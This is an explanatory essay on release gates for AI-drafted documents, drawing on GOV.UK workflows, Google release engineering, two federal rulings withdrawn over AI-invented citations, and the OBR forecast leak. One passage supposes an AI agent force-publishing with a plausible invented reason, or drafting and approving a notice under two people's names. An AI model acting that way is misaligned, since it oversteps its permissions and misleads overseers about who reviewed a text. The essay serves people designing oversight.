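# Release gates for AI-drafted documents in high-stakes institutions

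## What a release gate is and how documents get past one

A release gate is a point that a document cannot pass until it meets one or more stated conditions, such as a colleague's approval, a clean result from an automated check, or the arrival of a set date and time. Institutions had such gates long before computers. A partner read the audit letter before it left the firm, and a duty officer cleared the signal before the operator sent it. Gates matter more now because courts, ministries, hospitals, consultancies and military staffs issue AI-drafted documents, meaning those in which a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) wrote all or most of the text. Some of these documents have gone out without review or with errors.

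A document is released when it reaches people who may act on it, inside or outside the institution. A briefing that reaches a minister counts as released even if the public never sees it.

### One notice, from prompt to printout

An invented example shows where an institution can place release gates. A medical-device regulator learns that the battery in one model of infusion pump, a machine that feeds drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate, can fail without sounding an alarm. A safety officer gives a language model the manufacturer's report and asks it to draft a notice to hospitals. The model produces a well-written draft in half a minute, but the draft gives the last affected serial number as 48000 instead of 84000, the number in the manufacturer's report.

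The draft goes into a draft store, the system where the regulator keeps unreleased versions. GOV.UK, the British government's website, has a real one. Its technical documentation, *How the draft stack works*, explains that the publishing tools copy every change to the draft store as soon as an editor saves it, but to the live store only on publication. A department can restrict a draft to particular people, or generate a link so that an outsider can check the facts. *Improving GOV.UK Publishing* (2026), an account by dxw, an agency working on the site, reports that the government is moving from pages packaged and stored in advance to pages that the system generates on request. A regulator would still need some way to keep drafts separate from live documents.

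A program can then check that the links work and that the pump model is in the regulator's register. After that, a person reads the draft. On GOV.UK, under *Send standard content types for review*, the writer selects "Submit for 2nd eyes" and sends an editor the link, because the system doesn't alert anyone automatically. If the editor rejects the text, it goes back to draft status. This step follows separation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a document or change cannot also approve it. In banking, the rule exists largely to stop fraud. *Talk more, queue less* (2017), a post on the Inside GOV.UK blog, instead explains that someone who has spent a long time on a page struggles to read it as a newcomer would. The post is mostly about how to shorten the editing process that includes this check.

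At 15:10 the head of device safety signs off on version 6. A sign-off is a recorded approval of one exact version by a named person who answers for it. If the officer then reopens the document to fix a comma and also asks the model to tighten the second paragraph, the result is version 7, which nobody has approved. Guidance from the UK Department for Education accordingly puts the second-person check on the final version, in context.

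The regulator schedules the notice for 07:00 on Wednesday, when hospital shifts change. GOV.UK editors can also schedule a document, or publish it at once. Under *Publish standard content types*, an editor with an urgent document and no colleague available can bypass the gate and "force publish" it without review. The system requires a reason and marks the page "not reviewed" until an editor approves it.

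The page goes live at 07:00 and an email goes to subscribers. By 09:00 the notice is in hospital inboxes, on a shared drive, and taped to the wall of a nurses' station. At 11:20 a hospital engineer calls about the serial numbers.

The regulator now needs a rollback, a return to the state before the release. For a document, that means withdrawing it and correcting the people who relied on it, and the correction is much harder. When an editor withdraws a GOV.UK page, it stays at its address under a banner and subscribers get no email, according to *Withdraw or unpublish standard content types*. *Retire outdated content* adds that the page's attachments stay reachable through Google. Unpublishing the page as "published in error" goes further, removing the page and, for some types of content, emailing subscribers. Even then, the national web archive may still hold a snapshot, and the sheet on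 the wall stays up until someone takes it down.

### Where the practice comes from

Most of this vocabulary comes from software, where release engineering is the discipline of building and delivering programs. Its best-known account is Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by the engineers who keep the company's services running. Google has since published a completely rewritten edition, so the original chapters show where the practice came from but are only loose evidence of what the company does today.

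It starts with a repeatable build. A build turns the code that programmers write into the program that machines run. Google's *Release Engineering*, a chapter of that book, sets the standard that two people who build the same revision on different machines should get identical results. Each finished package carries a unique hash, a short code computed from its contents, which identifies the version. Tests run every time a programmer submits a change. Google's engineers run them again on the version due for release, because late fixes can produce a version that exists nowhere else, and record that it passed. Access controls determine who may approve a change, create a release or deploy one. Some teams removed people from the last step and deployed every build that passed all its tests, a model they called "Push on Green".

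Tests still miss problems. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) reports that Google's engineers had seen so many outages follow new releases that they came to assume any release might contain a bug. Staged release limits how many people a bug affects, because a new version goes to a small audience first and to more people only if no problem appears. Google's engineers call this canarying, after the canaries that miners took underground to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in the book's companion volume, gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If the version receives all the traffic, 20% of all requests fail. If it receives only 5%, the overall failure rate is 1%, and the engineers can roll back before most users have encountered the fault.

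After an incident, somebody writes a postmortem, an account of how it happened and what the organisation will change. Google's *Postmortem Culture* says these should be blameless, on the assumption that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew. The idea came from healthcare and aviation, where mistakes can kill and people who fear punishment hide them. In one of the chapter's stories, an engineer's well-tested release took down a critical service. He rolled it back at once, the outage lasted four minutes, and his colleagues gave him two bonuses and a round of applause.

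It is hard to picture a ministry doing that. A postmortem that blames nobody is also in tension with a sign-off, which exists to name somebody. An institution can use both if the sign-off settles who decides and the postmortem is used to examine why the decision looked right at the time.

### Three ways to fail

The pump notice could have gone wrong in other ways, and a gate that stops one kind of failure may do nothing about another.

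Suppose the officer had uploaded version 4 by mistake. An unapproved version would have gone out, and closer reading by the head of device safety would not have helped, because she read a different file. The publishing system can prevent this failure if it compares the uploaded file with the approved version and blocks anything else. A habit of review is weaker protection than it looks, because a draft can miss the review, and a step that a draft can miss is not a gate by the definition above. Two US federal judges, Neals (2025) and Wingate, described several levels of review as standard practice in their chambers when they explained orders that staff had prepared with AI help. In Neals's case, an early draft reached the public docket without going through that review.

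An approved document can still go out too early or to the wrong audience. Version 6 might be correct but appear on Tuesday night, before the manufacturer has replacement batteries to offer, or go to the press list instead of the hospital list. Sign-off can't prevent this, because the document already has it. The gates that apply here are controls on storage, timing and distribution, which govern who can open the draft store, whether a stranger can guess the file's address, and which list the system will use. In November 2025, such controls failed for the UK's budget forecast, a document written by people. NCSC's *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), the investigation by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, counted at least 24,701 downloads and found no evidence that anyone had pressed the publish button early.

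In the example, the right version went to the right people at the right hour, but its content was wrong, so it fits neither of these cases. Only a check on the content can catch such an error, whether a reviewer or a program compares the serial numbers with the manufacturer's report. A report on AI agents that the consultancy KPMG published in October 2025 seems to belong in this group. KPMG withdrew it after UBS, the NHS and others disputed its claims about them, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, though AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI's role as unconfirmed.

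The distinction helps an institution choose the right gate after a failure. For example, it would be a mistake to respond to a leak by adding a second proofreader, or to a false statement by tightening the password policy.

### What AI drafting changes

All of these failures are older than language models. AI drafting changes how often they are likely to happen, most obviously by increasing the volume of documents. At the US Department of Transportation, where a complex rule can take months or years to write, staff could use a version of Google's Gemini model to produce a proposed rule in minutes or even seconds, according to a ProPublica investigation that Undark (2026) republished. According to meeting notes that ProPublica reviewed, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone."

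AI speeds up drafting without speeding up human review. Suppose the regulator's editor has five hours a week for review, which allows an hour per notice for five notices but only ten minutes each for thirty. Suppose also that one draft in ten contains a serious error and that the editor's catch rate, the share of serious errors that a check finds before release, is 80%. At five notices a week, about one bad notice gets out every ten weeks. At thirty a week, six get out in the same period, even if the editor keeps the same catch rate with a sixth of the time per notice. If hurrying halves the catch rate to 40%, eighteen get out. The figures are made up, but more bad notices would get out at any institution that adds drafts without adding readers.

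The errors may also be harder to see. A junior official who does not know which pumps the fault affects tends to leave a gap or write something vague, and an experienced editor learns to check such places. A language model can fill the same gap with a specific, fluent and false sentence, so polish is no longer a rough sign that somebody took care over a text. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, adds to the problem.

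Software agents are AI systems that carry out a series of actions as well as return text. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has announced agents for work that includes monitoring products already on the market, with optional use by staff and human oversight. It also reports that the 2026 version of Elsa, the agency's staff chatbot, adds custom agents and document generation. Whether such an agent can publish depends on the account someone gives it. If it works through an officer's login, it can do whatever the officer can. An agent with an editor's rights on a system like GOV.UK's could force publish a document and enter a plausible reason. Separation of duties can also fail. If one model drafts the notice under the officer's name and approves it under the editor's, the log shows two people even though the model did both jobs and no person read the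 notice.

### Where documents differ from software

"Push on Green" works to the extent that the tests reflect what users need, but no test suite exists that can check whether a document is true. A program can check that a link opens, that a cited case exists, or that a serial number has five digits. It can also compare the notice with the manufacturer's report if someone has specified which numbers to compare. It can't establish whether the report itself is right, or whether "check the battery before each use" is sound advice on a busy ward, because the answers depend on facts outside the file.

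A false sentence in a document also triggers no automatic alert. When a faulty program reaches its first 5% of users, error messages pile up within minutes, and engineers can compare those users with the other 95%. A hospital that reads a wrong serial number in a document puts its pumps back into service, and everything looks normal. The regulator learns of the mistake when a reader happens to recognize it and calls. For the KPMG report, that took about eight months.

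Repeatable builds do not carry over neatly either, because a language model can produce two different texts from the same prompt. An institution that approves a prompt, a template, or a model that did well last month has therefore not approved the notice the model generates today. This is the strongest reason to tie sign-off to a particular text.

A faulty document also stays wherever people have saved, printed or forwarded it, whereas Google's engineers can roll back a faulty web service so that the next visitor gets the old version. The document's errors spread further once others quote it. Edward Tian, who runs the AI-detection firm GPTZero, uses the phrase "secondary hallucinations" for false claims that people and AI systems pick up from trusted reports, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*.

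Documents do have the advantage of being easier to check than large programs, whose behaviour nobody can fully predict by reading the code. One person can check a two-page notice line by line against its sources in an afternoon, but it is hard to get that much time.

### Three positions and four questions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what checks an AI draft should pass before release. Some want a named person to approve every document, because someone who must answer for a text will read it carefully. Others want the publishing system to block unapproved releases, because people in a hurry skip steps when they can. A third group wants light gates and fast correction, because some errors will pass any gate and delaying a warning can also cause harm.

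How much assurance a signature provides depends on whether reviewers actually catch errors in fluent machine text. A technical barrier can stop false documents as well as unapproved ones only if automated checks help detect errors. Fast correction is a real alternative only if an institution can release a document in stages or withdraw it; otherwise the institution can only apologize. How strict a gate any of the three camps should want for a particular document depends on whether the gate's benefits justify the delay.

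## The case for named human sign-off

Defenders of named sign-off want institutions to require it before releasing any consequential document. A document is consequential if somebody's liberty, money, health or legal position may depend on it, as with a court order or a safety notice. The rule applies whether the drafter is a junior official, a contractor or a language model.

### Someone to answer for the text

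A language model cannot answer for a text in any useful sense. A court cannot fine it, a professional body cannot strike it off, and a hospital engineer cannot call it about the serial numbers. Responsibility therefore falls to the institution, where no particular person holds it unless somebody has accepted it in advance. In the infusion-pump example, the safety officer could reasonably assume that the editor would check the numbers, and the editor could reasonably assume that the officer had copied them from the manufacturer's report. With sign-off, one person knows beforehand that she will be responsible for any mistake. That gives her a reason to ask for the report, and the standing to hold the notice for a day when her superiors want it released.

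Someone also has to judge whether the document suits its purpose, because a text can be accurate in every sentence and still be unsuitable. A notice that tells hospitals to take pumps out of service at once may describe the fault correctly but do harm in a hospital with no spares. A legal opinion may quote a real case accurately even though the case was decided on a different point. Reviewers need knowledge of wards or of law to see such problems. Trials are needed to measure how often reviewers with that knowledge do see them when the machine text is fluent and many other drafts are waiting.

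Courts can also enforce sign-off. In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a litigant without one, to sign every pleading and written motion. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless the lawyer or litigant promptly fixes the omission. The signer represents that the filing serves no improper purpose and that existing law or a non-frivolous argument supports it (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025). Before signing, they must make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Because these duties come with the signature, a lawyer who signs an AI-drafted brief is as responsible for it as if they had written it themselves.

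Judges have penalized attorneys for AI errors in court filings. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge found fictitious citations in three filings, barred the California attorney responsible from representing the plaintiffs, and ordered the attorney to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In a Mississippi dispute over a lawyer's fees, a federal judge removed all four attorneys after finding AI-created errors in both sides' briefs, according to Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs*.

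The prospect of a penalty does not make every signer read what they sign. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented content, had found 808 cases in the United States by March 2026, according to D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First*. That figure is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings the signers checked properly, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts does not systematically track such incidents nationally.

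### Laws that ask for a reviewer

Amazon reportedly adopted a sign-off rule for AI-assisted code, and legislators have begun to write similar rules for documents. California's Senate Bill 524, in force since 1 January 2026, requires police reports prepared wholly or partly with AI to disclose its use. The officer must sign the report to verify that they have reviewed its contents and that the facts are true. The agency must also keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report.

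The law's best provision is the requirement to keep the draft, because it helps other people judge whether the officer reviewed it before signing. A supervisor or a court can compare the draft with the signed report to see what the officer changed. An officer whose reports always match their drafts exactly has probably stopped reading them, though a single match may just mean the draft was good.

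The European Union's AI Act requires less. Under Article 50(4), an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and "a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility" for publishing it. A ministry that holds editorial responsibility can therefore omit the label once somebody has reviewed the text, which gives it an incentive to carry out the review.

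The article requires only a weak form of sign-off, though. A "legal person" can be a company or a public body, so the institution may hold the responsibility without naming anyone. The article also sets no standard for how careful the review must be. An editor who only skims a page for tone has arguably reviewed it, and a ministry that wants to avoid the label has an incentive to accept that as review.

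### Two drafts on the public docket

Judges put their names to what they issue, but Rule 11 applies to the people who file papers with the court, and litigants cannot sanction a judge. On 23 July 2025, federal judges withdrew two AI-assisted rulings. *AI ruling?* (Vance and Bose, 2025) quotes Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, on one of them: "If an attorney does this, a judge can demand explanations." She added that it does not work in the other direction.

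A law-school intern in the chambers of Judge Julien Neals in Newark, New Jersey, used ChatGPT for legal research on an opinion in a shareholder suit against CorMedix, a biopharmaceutical company. On 30 June, an early draft of the opinion went onto the public docket, along with an order letting the suit proceed. The ruling stood for 23 days. Chambers learned of the errors from the losing side, in a 22 July letter from Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for CorMedix, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*.

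His letter, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion After Lawyers Complained* (2025), lists numerous quotations that do not appear in the decisions the opinion attributed them to. It also lists three cases in which the court dismissed the suit but the opinion said the court had refused to. Those cases were real, so a program that checks only whether a cited case exists would have passed them.

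Shareholders in a similar suit against Outlook Therapeutics had cited the opinion as persuasive precedent before Neals withdrew it, Above the Law reports. He filed a corrected version on 19 August, according to Law360's *In re CorMedix Inc. Securities Litigation*.

The other ruling temporarily blocked a Mississippi law. Teachers, students and others had challenged the 2025 act, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. A law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as what Wingate calls a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public material from the docket. The court issued an early draft on 20 July as a temporary restraining order, which stops one side from acting until the court can hear the matter properly.

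*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) describes an order that named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case. The order also attributed to the statute four phrases it does not contain, including "critical race theory", and relied on declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the record. It stood for three days, until a corrected order replaced it on 23 July, the day after the state's lawyers pointed out the errors.

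ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* quotes the state's lawyers as saying that the replacement was stamped 20 July but signed 22 July. The replacement also cited a 1974 appeals court decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, that Vance and Bose could not find when they looked for it that month. The state asked Wingate to explain the errors and restore the original to the docket. He refused and called the mistakes clerical.

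In both cases the people who noticed were lawyers with a client to protect and a reason to read every line. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* advises litigants to check any adverse decision for invented material, because this costs less than an appeal. That is sensible advice for a company with a law firm, but someone who receives a wrong benefits decision at home has nobody to check it.

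### Who answered, and when

Neither judge publicly explained the role of AI until Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both of them on 6 October 2025. In their replies, dated 20 and 21 October, Neals blames "human error" and Wingate "a lapse in human oversight", but neither identifies who put the draft on the docket or explains why it looked ready. Some sentences are identical in both letters, including the one about a draft "that should have never been docketed", so the letters aren't fully independent accounts.

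On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, threw out the longer-lasting injunction Wingate had since granted and ordered the case moved to another judge, but imposed no sanction. The panel confirmed that *Cousins* does not exist, and Judge Jerry Smith wrote of "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications" (quoted in Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). The AI errors were only part of the panel's criticism, as it also objected to how Wingate had read Supreme Court precedent.

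This gives some support to the case for sign-off. Smith suggested, "being charitable", that the court's "AI agent" might have been at fault for ignoring the law, but the consequence fell on the judge whose name was on the order. *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, had conceded at the hearing that the errors were serious and argued that "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order. That is a fair point about who made the decision, and it also makes Wingate responsible for the false reasons.

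However, accountability took 15 months and depended on luck. Wingate had removed the original order from public view, and the appeals judges could examine it only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion. California's rule on first drafts would have been useful here.

### What the judges changed

Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing and says that he has enhanced his "multi-level opinion review policy", but he does not describe how. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to independently review every draft opinion, order and memorandum decision before it reaches him. His staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw, a commercial database of court decisions, and attach the printouts to the final draft.

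The printing rule is a good one because nobody can print *Cousins* from Westlaw, and a judge who receives a draft without printouts knows that somebody has skipped a step. But the rule only catches errors involving cases. It would not have exposed the errors involving the 11 plaintiffs, the four declarations and the phrases from the statute. To catch those, Wingate depends on the second clerk to compare the draft with the record.

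The federal judiciary as a whole has asked for less than either judge. On 31 July 2025, eight days after the two withdrawals, it sent interim guidance to all its courts. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' letter to Grassley, the guidance says users should independently verify everything an AI tool produces, should not delegate core judicial functions such as deciding cases to AI, and should consider whether to disclose that they used it. It holds judges, other users and "those who approve the use of AI" all accountable for the work, rather than one named person for each document. These are recommendations, and outsiders cannot read the original wording because the judiciary declined to share a copy with FedScoop for its article *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails*.

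As of September 2026, the guidance had no permanent successor. Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the judiciary's 24-member AI task force, said it had prepared 30 recommendations and that more work might follow over the next year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report relaying Reuters.

### The drafts that went round the reviewers

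Critics of sign-off can point to real cases, since both drafts skipped their chambers' usual review, including the citation-checking software whose results the clerks verify. A draft that skips the existing reviewers could skip an additional one too. Wingate's second clerk and Neals's enhanced review both come before the judge finishes with a text. Both judges say things went wrong when the file went onto the docket, but neither mentions any change to that step.

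In the Mississippi case, Arrington describes the first restraining order as one that Wingate signed on 20 July. If so, the document carried a signature that recorded no review. This can easily happen in an electronic system, where a signature may be a line of text that is in the template from the first draft. A typed name of that kind identifies whom to blame but is no evidence that the person approved the version the reader has.

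Defenders of sign-off have a good reply: the sign-off that failed in both chambers was only a custom, and the filing system should enforce it as a condition. If the system had required the judge's personal approval and prevented clerks from entering it for him, both drafts would have stayed in chambers, no matter who tried to post them or why.

This reply is a major concession, because if the system has to enforce the signature, then a sense of responsibility did not stop the draft. A person who is accountable for a text may still not see it before it goes out. When somebody posts a file by mistake, the protection comes from the software, which checks for a recorded signature. On this point, supporters of named sign-off and supporters of technical barriers are asking for the same system.

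Advocates of sign-off can still argue that content needs human judgment. Software can establish that a judge approved version 9, but only the judge can decide whether it deserves approval. The replacement order in Mississippi weakens their case. Wingate signed it on 22 July, the same day the state's lawyers set out the original's errors, when he and his staff had every reason to check the text closely. The order still cited *Cousins*. A filing system that required his approval would have let it through.

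One order can't show how good judicial review usually is. Wingate does not explain whether the replacement went through the full review process, and because chambers issued it within a day, it may have had little review. He writes in his letter, "I manage a very busy docket." The Volokh Conspiracy suggests that some judges will probably add the necessary layers of review and that others, who delegate much of their work to clerks, probably will not. If sign-off were compulsory, judges in the second group would approve drafts without reviewing them more closely.

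An institution that requires named human sign-off has to decide how many documents one person may sign and give that person enough time to read them. Otherwise it will have a complete record of approvals and an obvious person to punish, but little protection for the people who rely on the documents.

### Banning AI drafts

A ban on AI drafting is the strictest form of the same view. The reasoning is that if only a person can answer for a text, a person should write it, because writing about a case normally requires looking at it. A ban also limits the number of drafts to what people can write themselves, which reduces reviewers' workload. Neals forbids his clerks and interns to use generative AI for legal research or for drafting opinions and orders. California Courts' *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025) describes a model policy that lets the state's courts go further and prohibit generative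 AI altogether.

Neals already had a ban, which he had given his staff verbally, and the intern's law school had a strict prohibition too. The intern broke both and told nobody. A written policy removes the excuse of ignorance and makes discipline easier, but it does little to reveal AI use. A filing system can reject a file that lacks an approval, but it can't reliably detect whether a person wrote the text, so a ban is harder to enforce automatically than the sign-off rule it is meant to strengthen.

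A ban on AI may even make review worse, because it gives interns who use ChatGPT anyway a reason to keep quiet. If they were allowed to use it on condition of saying so, they would have a reason to flag the passages that need checking. A clerk who believes that nobody in chambers uses AI also has less reason to wonder whether a quotation exists. In his letter, Wingate describes more checking but no ban.

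It is also hard to define what a ban covers. Neals exempts ordinary research tools with built-in AI, including the citation checker his own clerks use, because users cannot avoid it. As research tools begin to offer summaries and draft paragraphs, a clerk may break the ban without opening a chatbot.

Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that some judges and law professors think the ban was a mistake for a different reason: courts have more to gain from using the technology. Thomas gives an example in remarks relayed by InternetUA. In the previous year, people without lawyers brought 49% of the appeals in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Their papers were often handwritten, and the court has used AI to turn them into readable text. A court that prohibited generative AI entirely could lose this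 use too. A ban limited to drafting opinions would still allow it, but reviewers would have to check every quotation as if somebody had broken the ban.

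## The case for making unapproved release technically impossible

Supporters of technical barriers assume that even conscientious staff will eventually upload the wrong file, tick the wrong box or skip a review at the end of a long day. They argue that the publishing system should therefore block any document without a recorded approval, no matter who tries to release it. This rule would have stopped the two court drafts.

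The best-documented evidence is the early release of the UK's budget forecast on 26 November 2025. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is a small independent body that forecasts the economy and the public finances. It normally publishes its *Economic and fiscal outlook* when the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, finishes the Budget speech, because traders could profit from seeing the figures sooner. People wrote this forecast, so the incident isn't evidence about the quality of AI drafts, but an AI-drafted file on the same website would have leaked the same way.

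### A draft area that was open to anyone

The OBR ran its website on WordPress, a common publishing program, and rented server space from WP Engine, a US company. WordPress lets editors prepare a page in advance and keeps it behind a login until its release time. Outsiders could guess the forecast's address because the addresses followed a similar pattern from one edition to the next. The BBC (2025) reported that the previous year's address contained "OBR_Economic_and_fiscal_outlook_Oct_2024" and that the new file had the same title with "November_2025" at the end. According to The Stack, a technology news site that quotes the OBR's first investigation, those involved assumed that WordPress would block anyone who tried the address early. The guessable address did harm only because the login protection did not work.

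The forecast, however, was not behind the login. The OBR handled downloads with Download Monitor, a WordPress add-on. As the NCSC explains, the add-on's default setup hides a file's real location and handles every request itself, so it can block requests made before a set time. But readers then have to download a PDF and open their own copy. The "Redirect to file" option instead sends them straight to the file, so they can read it in the browser. The add-on's documentation warns that users can then "bypass Download Monitor and share the direct file URL". The option also required the OBR's upload folder to be readable by anyone on the internet.

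The forecast leaked because its address was predictable, the folder was open, and the practice was to upload it before the speech, to an area everyone involved believed was private. If any of these had been different, the forecast would probably have stayed secret until its release.

The NCSC could not establish who turned the option on, or when. It suggests the option may have been meant to make PDFs easier to read or to help the site cope with heavy traffic. The plugin was in place by January 2023, and staff followed their usual procedure on Budget day. Someone had probably made the mistake in a settings menu long before then, and a signature on the forecast would not have corrected it.

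This makes the incident awkward evidence for technical barriers, because the OBR thought it had one. Staff relied on an access control that somebody had disabled, and nobody had tested it from outside. A ministry that never tests its barrier may also be relying on one that doesn't work.

The same flaw exposed the March 2025 forecast, which outsiders fetched 16 times during the Chancellor's Spring Statement. According to HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026), Reuters has said publicly that it accessed that forecast early. Reuters sent out alerts from 12:44, while the Chancellor was still speaking. These were a public warning, but the review found no evidence that anyone at the OBR or the Treasury noticed.

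### The failed takedown

The NCSC found that the first request for the November forecast's web address arrived at 15:22 on 25 November, the afternoon before the Budget, and that the site received 534 requests before the file was there. Of these, 520 had the same unusual browser signature and came from four internet addresses at a single provider. They arrived every 60 to 90 seconds for hours at a time, so the NCSC considers it highly likely that a program sent them. It could not identify who was responsible.

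The OBR's web developer received the forecast by email at 11:02 on Budget day and began uploading documents at 11:30. At 11:35 one of the four IP addresses downloaded the whole file. Reuters sent an alert with a headline tax figure at 11:41. The logs showed only 13 successful downloads by then, two of them previews generated by messaging apps. OBR staff heard about the leak at 11:43 from a journalist at another outlet.

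At 11:53 the staff and the developer tried to remove the file, but they struggled to reach the controls because the site was overloaded. At about 12:01 they turned on password protection for the whole site, but this does not seem to have blocked access. The developer renamed the file at 12:07, and in the same minute a copy appeared in the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages. The Chancellor did not begin speaking until 12:34.

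Renaming the file blocked access to the original, but stored copies remained available. WP Engine used Cloudflare, whose servers around the world store copies of web pages and files so that a busy site does not have to send out each one itself. A direct customer of Cloudflare can log in and delete every stored copy at once. The NCSC understands that the OBR had a contract only with WP Engine. OBR staff tried to clear the copies through WP Engine's dashboard at 12:02 and 12:08, but Cloudflare kept serving some until 16:16. It served 1,869 full copies after the renaming, only 128 of them after 13:00.

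Two of the OBR's non-executive directors led the first investigation, which took less than a week. It counted 43 downloads and, according to the BBC, found that 33 minutes passed between the first access and the takedown. The NCSC later counted at least 24,701 downloads and traced the last stored copy to four hours and 41 minutes after the first. The first investigators undercounted because they lacked the logs for the stored copies, not because they were careless. The OBR did not own those logs and had to request them through its host.

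The total of 24,701 downloads includes partial ones. The Treasury's review describes them all as full, but the NCSC's breakdown adds up to 22,416 full downloads. The NCSC's rough lower estimate is that 14,110 people opened the forecast before the speech ended.

An institution needs access to these logs to tell whether its barrier worked. Without them, the OBR's first postmortem missed more than 99% of the downloads. The NCSC could not check any forecast before March 2025 because no logs older than 12 months were available.

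The leak moved UK government bond prices, and Richard Hughes, the OBR's chair, resigned on 1 December, the day the first investigation reported.

### Where to publish the next forecast

The NCSC compared four options for later forecasts, the first of which has three versions.

| Option | How it would work | Main drawback, according to the NCSC |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Existing site, with "Redirect to file" off | Download Monitor handles every request and opens the file at a set time | A plugin bug or update could expose the file, and nothing stops an administrator from entering the wrong date |
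| 1b. Existing site, with another plugin | A different plugin times the release | The same dependence on a plugin |
| 1c. Existing site, with a publishing pipeline | An internal system holds the file and sends it to the site at the release time | The OBR would have to develop and maintain it, and test it before every release |
| 2. Outside file host | A provider such as Amazon or Microsoft stores the file | Staff could misconfigure the more complex controls |
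| 3. New website | Suppliers build a site around the OBR's needs | High continuing cost, and very unlikely to be ready for the next forecast |
| 4. GOV.UK | The government's central digital team runs the platform, which has scheduled release built in | Moving the whole site would take a lot of work |

The NCSC recommended GOV.UK because departments already use it to publish sensitive documents at set times, and because the OBR would not have to maintain it. If moving the whole site proved too hard, the OBR could keep its own site and put only the forecast on GOV.UK. The NCSC rejected the two plugin options as too risky. It thought the pipeline, the outside host and the new website would all need a larger IT team than the OBR has.

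That is sound advice for an organisation with 55 staff and no IT department. A large ministry or hospital group might do better with the pipeline, because it keeps the file off the public server until release. The outside host offers less than it seems to, because somebody still has to change the file's access settings at publication, or, as the NCSC puts it, "the problem has simply been moved". The objection about wrong dates also applies more widely than the table suggests, since a scheduler on any platform will release a file on the wrong date if that is the date entered.

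The OBR and the Treasury accepted the recommendation. On 3 March 2026 the Treasury published the *March 2026 Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) on GOV.UK for the OBR. Supporting material and detailed tables were due to appear on the OBR's own site. According to the OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026), its future statutory and market-sensitive publications will also go on GOV.UK. The OBR also stopped announcing its full forecast timetable in advance. *Autumn 2026 forecast date announced* (2026) gave only the publication date, with the remaining details to follow on the day.

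GOV.UK also hosted the forecast for the Budget on 28 October 2026, the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026). HM Treasury's *Budget 2026 in full* (2026) went live at 13:30. The OBR's *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (2026), a post on its own website, followed at 13:36, and that site also offered a copy of the forecast. The post's header contains a version number that appears to belong to Download Monitor, so the OBR may still use the plugin. The second copy does no harm if staff upload it after GOV.UK has released the first, but if they upload it earlier, its safety again depends on the OBR's own settings.

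The move reduced the OBR's independence. Its founders thought a separate website important because the OBR judges the Treasury's plans. According to Nation.Cymru, the first investigation suggested that the OBR could either use the government's platform but choose its own moment to publish, or have the Treasury publish for it, with safeguards for "real and perceived independence". The Treasury says the arrangement gives it no information it would not already have had. Even so, whoever operates a release barrier can also hold a document back, so an institution should decide who will operate the barrier before building it.

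### Two lapses at Anthropic

In March 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had two lapses within a week. Anthropic attributed both to human error, and no AI agent published anything on its own in either case.

The first incident closely resembled the OBR's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported that anyone who knew how to request them could access nearly 3,000 unpublished files linked to the company's blog, including details of an unreleased model and a private event for chief executives. Anthropic's publishing system made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private, and nobody had done so for some files. The company fixed the problem after Nolan's magazine, Fortune, alerted it. It said its AI tools had played no part in the problem.

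If files are public by default, each forgotten setting exposes a file, whereas with a private default the file stays off the website and somebody will soon complain. Staff can be equally forgetful in both cases, so the default does more for safety than a reminder to be careful.

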